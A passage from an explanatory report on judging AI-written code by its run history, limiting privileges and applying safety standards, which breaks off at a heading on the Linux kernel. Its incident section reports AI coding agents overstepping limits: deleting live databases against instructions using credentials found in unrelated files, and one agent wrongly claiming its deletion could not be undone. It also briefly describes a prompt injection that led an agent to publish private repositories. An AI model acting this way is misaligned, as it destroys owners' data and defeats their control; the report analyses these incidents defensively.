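∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. After its clean year, the importer therefore has a 50% chance of running cleanly for the next twelve months, and a 91% chance of running cleanly for the next five weeks. It would need 99 clean years to have a 99% chance of another clean year.

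This result holds only if the program and the way people use it stay the same, failures don't come in clusters, and somebody noticed every failure. It also leaves out anything else the owner knows about the program. Littlewood and Strigini's rule is therefore too pessimistic for a program with strong evidence from other sources, such as a formal proof, and could be too optimistic for one the owner has good reason to distrust.

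### What prior evidence adds

An assessor can use Bayesian inference to take such evidence into account. The assessor writes down a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure probability seems before the runs begin, and then updates it with the run record. Few people could honestly supply a complete prior for an AI-written importer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them.

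Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example. An assessor is 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and hopes to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Call the first figure ε, the second *b*, and the initial confidence θ. The most pessimistic reading is that the program fails at exactly the rate ε if the assessor is right, and just above *b* if not. If the runs are independent, the assessor's confidence after *n* clean ones is then at least:

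θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This comes to 88% after 10,000 clean runs and 99.6% after 50,000. An assessor who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would be only 63% confident after 10,000. Good prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the number of clean runs needed, which is a reason to test and review a program before relying on its record.

When prior evidence is weak, more clean runs are needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many clean runs an assessor needs for a 99% chance that the next 46 runs will succeed. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs about 4,600. The conservative method uses the same starting probabilities for three broad ranges of failure probability but assumes nothing about how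 probability is spread within each range, and it needs between 39,000 and 47,000. The shorter record seems sufficient mostly because of unjustified assumptions about that spread.

After a failure, some targets become unreachable. Suppose the earlier evidence can say only that the program might fail as rarely as once in 1,000 runs, without singling out any lower rate as likely. Once the program has failed, the conservative assessor can no longer assume that it is close to perfect. However many clean runs follow, the chance they can claim for the next 46 never exceeds:

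(1 − 0.001)⁴⁶ ≈ 95.5%

The owner who wants 99% would need better evidence from somewhere else, because running the program for longer would not provide it.

### Why more clean runs can lower confidence

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, but real runs often have something in common. If the importer's 3,000 archives all came from one office scanner, with the same structure and file name style, the record may amount to little more than one test repeated 3,000 times. Failures can also cluster, for instance when one failed run corrupts data that later runs depend on, or when a change in conditions makes a whole series of runs fail.

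Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor keep some doubt that runs are independent. Their model adds a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. If this is higher than the ordinary chance of failure, runs tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all runs succeed or all fail, so clean runs after the first add no evidence.

Take the assessor from the earlier example and suppose they think there is a 1% chance that runs tend to succeed or fail together. The conservative method then gives these results:

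| Clean runs | Lowest justified confidence if runs are independent | Lowest justified confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

With the doubt included, confidence rises at first and then collapses, even though no failures have been recorded. A program that fails only once in 100,000 runs should still fail about ten times in a million, so a million clean runs would be extraordinary. The assessor then has to consider other explanations, such as that all the inputs were easy or that the monitoring doesn't recognise failures. Either would produce a perfect record however unreliable the program was, so these explanations become more plausible as the record gets longer.

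The clean runs could also mean that the program is far better than the assessor hoped. The conservative method leaves out this possibility unless the assessor has evidence for it. Salako and Zhao find that clean runs can't undermine confidence in this way if there is a real chance that the program has no faults, as there might be for a small program with a proof. The collapse in confidence is best understood as a warning about the evidence, and doesn't mean that the program got worse.

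Even a slight doubt about whether the runs were independent can matter a great deal. In another of their examples, 100,000 clean runs supported an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 21,000 runs, with 99% confidence, if the runs were independent. A 0.35% doubt about independence raised that limit to one in ten. In other cases the independence assumption made little difference, particularly where the doubt was even smaller or the program might have been free of faults.

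A few recorded failures can help because they show that the monitoring works and that the runs do not all succeed or fail together. Confidence can then start to grow again, though it may take far more runs. To get some of this benefit without waiting for a real failure, the company could feed the importer a corrupt archive on a test machine and see whether the monitoring reports it.

### When a record counts

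Suppliers sometimes describe software as "proven in use", meaning that its service record is enough to justify relying on it. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical case, in which a customer has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to put that figure straight into the formula. But one run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shutdown, so the logs contain far fewer runs than hours. Each run also includes every input and its timing, and the same sequence will hardly ever occur twice, so the customer's future runs will not match the logged ones.

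Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions that a record has to meet. For the importer, four questions matter most.

The first is whether the code has changed since those runs. Repairs usually improve a program, but a bad one can make it worse by any amount, so Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the runs since the repair. The same applies after a change to the libraries it uses. This seems sensible for AI-written repairs, given how often the Claude models in *Securing AI-Generated Code* introduced a new type of warning while fixing an old one. Salako and Muhammad describe an even stricter rule from Littlewood and Wright, which counts the failure as if the repair had changed nothing. Under that rule, the assessor who needed about 4,600 clean runs would need a total of about 9,200 after one failure.

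A record also has to come from the same mix of inputs and conditions that the program will meet in use, called its operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two profiles must be identical, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a hidden maintenance mode. The developer leaves runs in that mode out of the records because they seem irrelevant to normal work. A new customer whose inputs otherwise match the records, but occasionally include that combination, will see regular failures. The importer's owner would face the same problem if the company opened uploads to the public after a year of archives from its own scanning room.

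A program can depend on its surroundings in ways nobody expects. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors jammed the signals, and the program soon stopped working properly. Privileges are part of a program's surroundings too, so the owner should not rely on the importer's record from an ordinary account once it runs as root, where the kernel no longer blocks stray writes.

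Finally, a clean run history is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed every failure. Many logs, like ordinary fuzzers, detect only crashes, so they would miss a file written to the wrong directory. A clean log of this kind is evidence that the importer rarely crashes, but it is almost no evidence about where the importer puts its files. The company could fix this by comparing the list of files on the machine before and after each import.

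Ordinary software can almost never meet every condition strictly. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a case in which the Linux kernel drew random numbers from memory left over from before it started, so it did not begin each run in the same state. Such details are worth months of work in a nuclear protection system, but the owner of a script with a limited role can reasonably accept a rough match to the conditions and treat the 3/n limit as approximate too.

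### Code that an agent writes afresh each time

Some agents do not keep the programs they write. Suppose a coding agent writes a new script every night to tidy a company's archive folder, runs it once and deletes it. After 300 clean nights, 300 different programs have each run once, so none of them has built up a run history.

The 300 clean nights are still evidence of how reliably the agent writes scripts. If the model, the instructions and the state of the folder have stayed much the same, the 3/n rule suggests that a newly written script fails less than about 1% of the time. This estimate has the same weaknesses as any other success rate, and the count would have to restart with a new version of the model.

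Keeping one good script is usually safer than generating a new one each night. A simple script that gives the same output for the same input will handle a familiar folder tomorrow as it did today, whereas a new script may contain a mistake that earlier ones didn't. The company could also test and review the saved script once and rely on that work every night. If conditions change so often that the script needs constant rewriting, the company has to judge each version before it runs, since no version will build up a record.

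### An attacker chooses the input

A more fundamental problem is that a run history describes the inputs that happened to arrive. Let Q(*d*) be the share of runs in which the program receives input *d*, and let F(*d*) be 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is then:

p = Σ Q(d) · F(d)

A clean record shows that this sum is small, but the reason could be that the program fails on very few inputs or that the inputs on which it fails are very rare. The difference hardly matters in honest use. It matters a great deal when someone wants the program to fail, because an attacker who knows one bad input can send it every time and raise the probability of failure from almost nothing to 1.

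The importer's path traversal flaw could therefore go unnoticed through 3,000 or three million ordinary archives, until an attacker sends a hostile one. The 3/n limit was correct for the archives the company used to receive, but it doesn't apply to the hostile archive.

Ladkin and Littlewood's maintenance mode has the same weakness. They note that an insider who knew the combination of inputs could keep the program unavailable almost continuously. The rarer the combination, the better the program's record would look before the insider used it.

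Attackers also undermine the assumption that failures are independent. If a hostile archive works on one copy of the importer, it will probably work on every copy, and the attacker can send it to all of them on the same day. Attacks are also more valuable against programs with more privileges, so a program that runs as root is more likely to receive carefully chosen inputs than one that can access only its own files.

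A longer record doesn't solve this. Even if hostile archives arrived during the year, a successful attacker would try to leave no trace, and a log that records only crashes would show the attack as another clean run. Security tests and reviews are better evidence because they involve deliberately looking for bad inputs. More generally, a run history can't reveal deliberate misbehaviour that happens only under conditions missing from the record.

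### Two flaws in PHP

Popular software seems to escape the limits that Butler and Finelli described, because millions of copies can run at once. A program on a million servers, each handling one request a second, would complete about 30 trillion runs in a year. If those runs were all clean and independent, the 3/n rule would put the failure probability below one in ten trillion.

PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, has a record of roughly this scale. In October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

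The fixes covered four release lines, PHP 8.2 to 8.5. PHP 8.2 came out in December 2022, so the flaws may have been in everyday use for almost four years. They could be newer, if a later update introduced them into all four lines, or they could be older. Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes sites on PHP 8.1 and earlier as the hardest to protect, which suggests that those versions have the flaws too.

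However old the flaws were, an enormous number of ordinary web requests had not made them widely known. InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes came out, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the fixes. Years of normal traffic gave a website's owner no useful estimate of what would happen that week.

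The number of requests may also overstate the evidence. Digital Matters links the flaws to old data that a PHP process carries over from one request to the next. If so, whether a request was safe depended partly on the requests before it. Ladkin and Littlewood would not count such requests as separate runs unless the process returned to the same starting state each time.

PHP's record is still good evidence that the language handles ordinary pages reliably, which a new language with no users would lack. Wide use also attracts people who search for flaws and report them, but that evidence comes from their searches, not from the number of clean runs.

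### What a clean history does support

Littlewood concludes that observing a system in use can justify only fairly modest claims about its reliability. He adds that this is a limit on what people can show in advance. Some systems have turned out to be extremely reliable in service, and the importer could be one of them, but its owner can't tell from one clean year.

The modest claims that a clean run history supports are often enough. Suppose a saved script that renames scanned documents every night has run 1,000 times on the same kind of files, with the same rights, and a separate check has confirmed the names each morning. The owner can reasonably expect it to fail on fewer than about one night in 330, and can easily repair a failure from a copy of the folder. Nobody outside the company can choose the script's inputs, so its past runs are a fair guide to future ones.

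The importer's 3,000 clean archives support a similar claim. If the company checked the results and keeps receiving archives from the same scanning room, it can expect the importer to unpack at least 999 in every 1,000 correctly. That estimate helps the company plan how many staff should handle failed imports, but it doesn't justify letting the importer accept archives from strangers while it runs as root.

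## How far can limiting privileges make up for doubts about the code?

A year without incidents did not justify running the document importer as root on archives from strangers. Its owner can look for better evidence about the code or limit what the importer can damage. Limiting the damage helps even if the code has a flaw that nobody ever finds. In several recent accidents, an AI agent's mistake caused serious damage because the agent had access that its task did not need.

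### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate test environment, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single deletion request. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion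 would affect only staging.

The agent was wrong to delete something on a guess, but its access made that error harmful. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the request and nothing would have been deleted.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the widest access possible. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment, while admitting that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

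Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but deletions through its API were immediate. Another customer had lost a volume because of this difference around 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the API skipped the delay. After the PocketOS case, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and recovered PocketOS's database.

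### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 an agent made by the software platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty.

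Here too, the agent's error was to act against instructions. It could reach live data because Replit at the time used one database for both testing and the published application, which SaaStr had not realised. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the platform did not enforce it.

The agent then said that the data could not be restored. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered it by hand. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test and production databases automatically.

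A case at Amazon is more disputed. The Standard, relaying Reuters and the Financial Times, reports that engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro change a system in December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* adds that employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

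Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, "not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and it denied that a second event had affected its cloud business. It also introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The two explanations are compatible, because the tool may have made a bad choice and the role allowed it to act on that choice in a live service.

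*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) similarly reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server.

### What case reports leave out

These reports can't show how often such accidents happen, or whether agents cause more of them than people with the same rights. Nobody knows how many agents had similar access on the same day and did no harm, and companies have little reason to publicise a deletion that they quietly reversed.

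The people who describe these incidents usually have something at stake. Crane blames two suppliers, Railway advertises its safeguards, and Amazon sells Kiro. Early accounts can also be wrong about the outcome. Crane wrote before the recovery, when the newest usable backup seemed to be three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, still lists significant data loss.

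An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence too, because the model writes it after the event and it may not describe what caused the action. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a backup could be restored, which is easy to check.

The reports are better evidence about access. A token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the agent from deleting the volume, whatever led it to try.

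### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

An owner can limit a credential by operation, resource and time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but with a common type of GitHub token the assistant gets roughly 40, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all of the user's repositories. In one reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented this.

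An expiry date limits how long a forgotten token is dangerous. If PocketOS's token had expired an hour after its last legitimate use, it would probably have been useless to the agent. But expiry does little to limit the damage from a token issued for the current task, because the nine seconds the agent needed would fit within any practical lifetime.

Most credentials grant much more access than they need to. Parkinson and colleagues cite one supplier's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had excess permissions. One likely reason is that a missing permission stops work immediately, while an unnecessary one goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

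*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make narrow rights more practical. Companies grant people rights by role because nobody has time to change them for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which rights the task needs. The paper adds that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a task description may be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may call for more access than the user intended. It recommends judging such systems by wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

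Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise in which an agent starts with few rights and can borrow more, within limits the owner sets. Borrowed rights expire automatically. They also have a price, which the agent sees while it is planning and pays from a limited budget. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of rights, by a factor of:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. One such combination is exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The factor is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third. Access to sensitive data counts until the session ends, even if the agent gives up that access, because the data may still be in its working memory. So far this is only a design, and Parkinson and colleagues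 say it is an open question how well it works in practice.

### Test systems, staged release and undo

Separating test and production systems keeps development mistakes in the test system. Replit now gives each application two databases, and its agent cannot modify the production one. The separation has to cover credentials as well. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could reach a token that worked in both staging and production.

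Changes still have to reach production. When a Replit user publishes an application, the platform applies changes in the test database's structure, including deleted columns, to the production database. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the application on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version a small share of the work and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. If a new version handles one in ten of the roughly 250 archives the importer receives each month, a fault can spoil only about 25 imports in the first month. But 25 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 11%, at the 95% confidence level used for run histories, so staged release mostly catches frequent faults. It offers little protection against a hostile archive, which has to reach the new version only once.

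If the new version fails, the company can roll back to the old one. This restores the program but not necessarily the data it has changed, so a full rollback also needs a saved copy of the data.

Some actions deserve a separate confirmation because nobody can reverse them. Crane wants cloud providers to require one that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Approval fatigue is a reason to keep such requests for rare and serious actions. Delaying the action relies less on someone paying attention when it is requested, as long as somebody notices within the 48 hours. But a delay protects only the operations it covers. For example, Replit keeps a removed database for seven days, but restoring rows deleted from a working database is a separate procedure.

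Backups limit the loss when everything else has failed, provided the program cannot reach them. PocketOS's ordinary backups were in the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both. Railway also kept disaster-recovery copies at another site. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the failure domain (everything that a single failure can reach). It adds that putting a warning in an agent's instructions does not remove any of the agent's capabilities.

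Keeping copies of data in several places does not protect it if one command can delete them all. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a case, not involving AI, in which Google Cloud deleted the data of a fund worth $124 billion. The fund's copies in different regions did not protect it from losing the data, but a backup with another company did.

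### Splitting the importer in two

If the importer runs as root only to assign each file to the right owner, the simplest fix is to stop assigning separate owners. All documents could belong to the importer's own account, and the application that displays them could check who may open each one. If the company needs separate owners, it can use privilege separation, which divides a program so that only a small part has the right to change file ownership.

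Most of the importer's code handles the archive, which is also where an attacker's input arrives. This code, the unpacker, can run in a sandbox. A much shorter second program, the mover, then gives the unpacked files to the customer who uploaded the archive.

| Program | Rights | Worst likely result of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacker | Read one archive, write to one empty directory, no network | Damages or alters the documents in that archive |
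| Mover | Read the unpacked files, write to the document store, change file owners there | Overwrites documents or gives them to the wrong customer |

The unpacker could still have the path traversal flaw, but a file name that leads out of the directory would reach nothing of value. The company should also limit memory, disk space and running time so that a huge archive cannot stop the server. Each archive needs a fresh directory, or one customer's archive could overwrite another's files.

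The mover still needs careful review, but it may be only a few dozen lines long, which makes tests, human review and even a formal proof more practical. It should take the customer's identity from the login record, never from the archive. It should accept only ordinary files, because a symbolic link from the archive could bring back the problem that the sandbox removed. Dai (2009) similarly warns in *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model* that code between the restricted and unrestricted parts of a program is extremely dangerous, because it has to check every request before passing it on.

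The simplest sandbox is a separate user account, whose limits the kernel enforces. A container also gives the program its own view of the files and network but shares the machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts another barrier between the program and the host but takes more memory and work to run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives cloud platforms the job of supplying such environments for agents, with restricted access to files and the network.

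### Weak code in a strong sandbox

A sandbox does not make a flaw less likely, but it makes the consequences smaller. Suppose that a successful attack on an importer with root rights costs 2,000 working hours, and that an attack confined to the sandbox costs half an hour. If *p* is the chance that the importer has the flaw and *s* is the chance that the sandbox fails too, the expected loss from one determined attack, in hours, is:

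p × [(1 − s) × 0.5 + s × 2,000]

The table uses the 74% rate of insecure programs from LSCBench's path-traversal tasks for an unchecked importer. The other percentages are invented for illustration.

| Importer | Chance of flaw | Expected loss as root | Expected loss in a sandbox that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 74% | 1,480 hours | 15 hours |
| Thoroughly checked | 1% | 20 hours | 0.2 hours |

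On these figures, an unchecked importer in a good sandbox is slightly safer than a thoroughly checked one running as root. Limiting privileges can therefore make up for much doubt about the code. Checking the code and sandboxing it is safer still, because an attacker then needs two unlikely flaws.

Almost all of the remaining 15 hours comes from the rare case in which the sandbox fails. Once the importer is confined, its owner therefore has good reason to spend time keeping the sandbox up to date and testing that its limits work. The calculation counts only repair time, so it leaves out harm that cannot be repaired, such as a leak of customers' documents.

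### Microsoft's attempt to grant rights by evidence

The owner could also have the computer set each program's rights automatically, based on information about the program. Microsoft built such a system, Code Access Security (CAS), into the .NET Framework, its platform for running applications. Microsoft's *Code Access Security* explains that ordinary access control gives a program the rights of the person who runs it, even if the program came from an unreliable source. CAS instead assigned different levels of trust to different pieces of code.

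When the platform loaded a piece of code, it collected what Microsoft called evidence, such as the place the code came from, the publisher's digital signature, and a fingerprint of the file. Administrators wrote policies that matched evidence to permissions. Several levels of policy applied at once, for example one for the whole company and one for the machine, and the code received only the permissions that every level allowed:

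G = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

Whenever code tried to do something sensitive, such as writing a file, the platform checked the whole chain of callers and allowed the action only if every piece of code in the chain had permission. Without this rule, an untrusted program could have written the file by calling a trusted library.

Microsoft abandoned CAS in stages. In 2009, Dai explained why the .NET Framework 4 would no longer apply the machine-wide policies by default. They were powerful but very hard to get right. Programs stopped working when someone moved them to a network drive, because their evidence had changed, and administrators had to rebuild their settings by hand for a new version of the platform. The policies also didn't apply to programs written outside .NET, so Dai argued that such rules belonged in the operating system.

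Applications that run other people's code could still put it in a .NET sandbox, but they now chose the sandbox's permissions directly, without evaluating evidence. Microsoft stressed at the time that it still supported this part of CAS, but later gave up on it too. Microsoft now says that CAS is no longer a security boundary, because code could gain extra rights in too many cases. It no longer issues security patches for such flaws, and recommends virtual machines, containers or user accounts instead of CAS.

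CAS would not have helped with the importer even if it had worked perfectly. Programs installed on a company's own machines normally had full trust, so the importer would have received every permission, including the ones its flaw makes dangerous. A signature can show who published a program, but not whether it checks its file paths.

Microsoft's experience is therefore not a strong argument against basing rights on evidence about how code behaves. The eBPF verifier does this when it checks a program before the kernel loads it. But the practical problems could easily return. A company that grants rights according to test results would have to update those rights after every change to the code, and people would look for ways around the system if it often blocked programs they needed.

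### When the task needs the dangerous right

Some programs cannot do their job without the privilege that makes them dangerous. A backup tool has to read everyone's files, and a script that removes expired accounts has to delete accounts. The owner can often limit the damage such a program could do but cannot rule it out. For example, the owner might cap the account script at 50 deletions a night and allow the backup tool to send data only to the backup server.

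Coding agents also need different rights for different tasks. In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires the right to change code. A user tired of granting extra rights may issue one broad token and leave it in place. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that current agents offered only limited control over privileges, and warned that malicious extensions can exploit users' tendency to grant too many.

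Agents don't reliably choose limited privileges, even when that option is available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models picked a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have been enough. The owner therefore has to enforce the limit outside the agent.

### Narrow rights and sensitive data

Read access alone can still expose a company's most sensitive information. Replit's agent can no longer change the production database, but for most applications it can read a constantly updated copy. The restriction on changes would have prevented the deletion at SaaStr, but the agent can still see customers' records, and restoring a backup doesn't undo a leak.

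Combinations of permissions are easy to overlook. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that each permission in a chain of actions may look harmless even when the whole chain is dangerous. An agent without access to sensitive data may also be able to approve someone else's access, which a review of its own permissions could miss.

A small change could give the importer the same problem. Its unpacker reads confidential documents and handles files from strangers, which is acceptable as long as it has no network connection. If a developer later lets it send documents to an outside translation service, an attacker who controls the unpacker might be able to use that connection to send confidential documents out of the company.

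## What do standards and organisations require before granting access?

After the document importer's owner has removed every right the job doesn't need, someone still has to justify the rights that remain. Engineers who build software for aircraft and industrial plants faced this problem long before AI could write code. Their standards set the evidence a developer must supply based on how much harm a failure could do. Rules for AI-written code are only a few years old, and the organisations that write them disagree about whether such code needs special treatment.

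### Aircraft software

DO-178C, which the aviation body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual standard for aircraft software. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, and that effect determines the software's level, from A to E. Levels A to D each have a list of objectives for the developer to meet, while Level E, which is for software whose failure would not affect safety, has none.

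| | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Worst effect of a failure | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft and many lives |
| Objectives | 26 | 71 |
| Objectives that need an independent check | 2 | 30 |
| How much of the code tests must cover | No set amount | Every line, and every condition must be shown to affect the outcome |

Suppose the importer writes a file only if its path is inside the import directory (P) and it is an ordinary file, not a link (Q). Level C requires only that a test run the line that writes the file, so one test with both conditions true is enough. Level B also needs a test in which the importer refuses to write. Level A needs at least three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only P false and one with only Q false, to show that each condition can change the result by itself.

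Like other coverage measures, this rule cannot reveal a missing path check, but DO-178C also requires developers to write down the requirements and link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If one requirement was to stay inside the directory, the lack of matching code would stand out, but the links would not expose the gap if nobody had written that requirement.

Besides testing, the developer has to plan the work, review the requirements and design, and control every later change. At Levels A, B and C, somebody must also review the source code. At Level A, the developer must also account for any machine code the compiler adds that has no counterpart in the source.

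DO-178C does not set a failure rate for software, partly because no practical amount of testing could demonstrate one failure in a billion hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that measurement will not suit every program but warns that leaving it out can mislead engineers. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if a part C fails, or if the software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. For small, independent failure probabilities, the total is roughly:

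A·B + C

B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. If the engineers give the software, A, an implausibly low failure probability such as 10⁻³¹, C accounts for nearly all the risk, so they work on C. If they can justify only 10⁻² for A, then A·B is 10⁻⁴, ten times the risk from C, and they have been improving the wrong part. The owner of a sandboxed importer could make the same mistake by treating either the code or the sandbox as perfect.

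Ashmore also points out that some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs. Ashmore reports a speed of 320 tests a second on each processor core for a real control program. At that speed, a 32-core machine would test every input in under four hours. The importer can't be tested this way because there are far too many possible archives.

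### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate how much the system has to reduce the risk of an accident, and this estimate determines its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For systems that act only when needed, SIL 1 requires failure on fewer than 1 in 10 demands, and SIL 4 on fewer than 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, about 30 demands without a failure would support a claim of SIL 1, and about 30,000 would support a claim of SIL 4.

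These targets apply to the whole safety function, including the sensor and the valve. For software, the standard instead recommends development methods according to the level. It makes no recommendation for or against formal methods at SIL 1 but highly recommends them at SIL 4, and a developer who leaves out a highly recommended method must justify the omission. The assessor must also be more independent at higher levels. Another person in the same department may assess a SIL 1 system, but a SIL 4 system needs an assessor from an outside organisation.

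Besides testing, IEC 61508 requires a hazard analysis, written safety requirements, competent staff and a new assessment of the effects of each change. It also allows service records as "proven in use" evidence, though few meet the conditions.

Neither standard applies to an ordinary company's document importer, and both deal mainly with accidents. Other standards cover attacks, including DO-326A for aircraft and IEC 62443 for industrial systems. But the principle behind the levels still applies to the importer, because the worst effect a program can have on a server depends largely on its rights. DO-178C also lets parts of a system have different levels if a failure in one can't spread to another. Splitting the importer into an unpacker and a mover helps in a similar way, because the part that needs the most evidence is then the small mover.

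### Putting the argument in writing

An assurance case is a written argument for why a program is safe, which test reports and reviews do not provide on their own. It starts with a precise claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. The National Research Council recommended assurance cases for dependable software in its 2007 report.

The main claim for the split importer could be that no uploaded archive can change files outside the uploader's part of the document store. The argument is that only the unpacker and the mover handle archives, so the claim is true if both stay within their limits and the server runs the versions that people checked.

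| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The unpacker can write only to one fresh directory | Sandbox settings, and security tests with hostile archives | The kernel enforces the sandbox |
| The mover writes only to the uploader's part of the store | Code review, tests with symbolic links, perhaps a formal proof | The login record names the right customer |
| The server runs the checked versions | A comparison of file fingerprints at each deployment | Nobody can change the files afterwards |

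Setting the argument out like this makes gaps easier to find. The main claim covers only changes to files, so the owner needs another claim about who can read them. The table omits a report that the importer unpacked 3,000 ordinary archives, because that report supports none of the three smaller claims.

A persuasive assurance case can also hide problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible for it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe. A coding agent could write a convincing case for the importer in minutes, so the owner should ask someone else to try to refute it.

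### NIST's rule for all code

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a set of general practices for developers, such as reviewing code, testing it and responding to vulnerabilities. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for organisations that build AI models or put them into other software, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). The profile does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, on the assumption that "all source code should be evaluated for vulnerabilities and other issues before use".

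Under this rule, the developer responsible for the importer has the same duties whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But the profile is voluntary for private companies and is meant as a starting point for planning, not a checklist. It does not set a minimum amount of evidence for code that will run as root.

NIST published a draft update of the main framework in December 2025. NIST's summary of the changes lists a new practice for continuous improvement and another for reliable software updates, but no separate requirements for AI-written code.

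### The Linux kernel's rule for submitters

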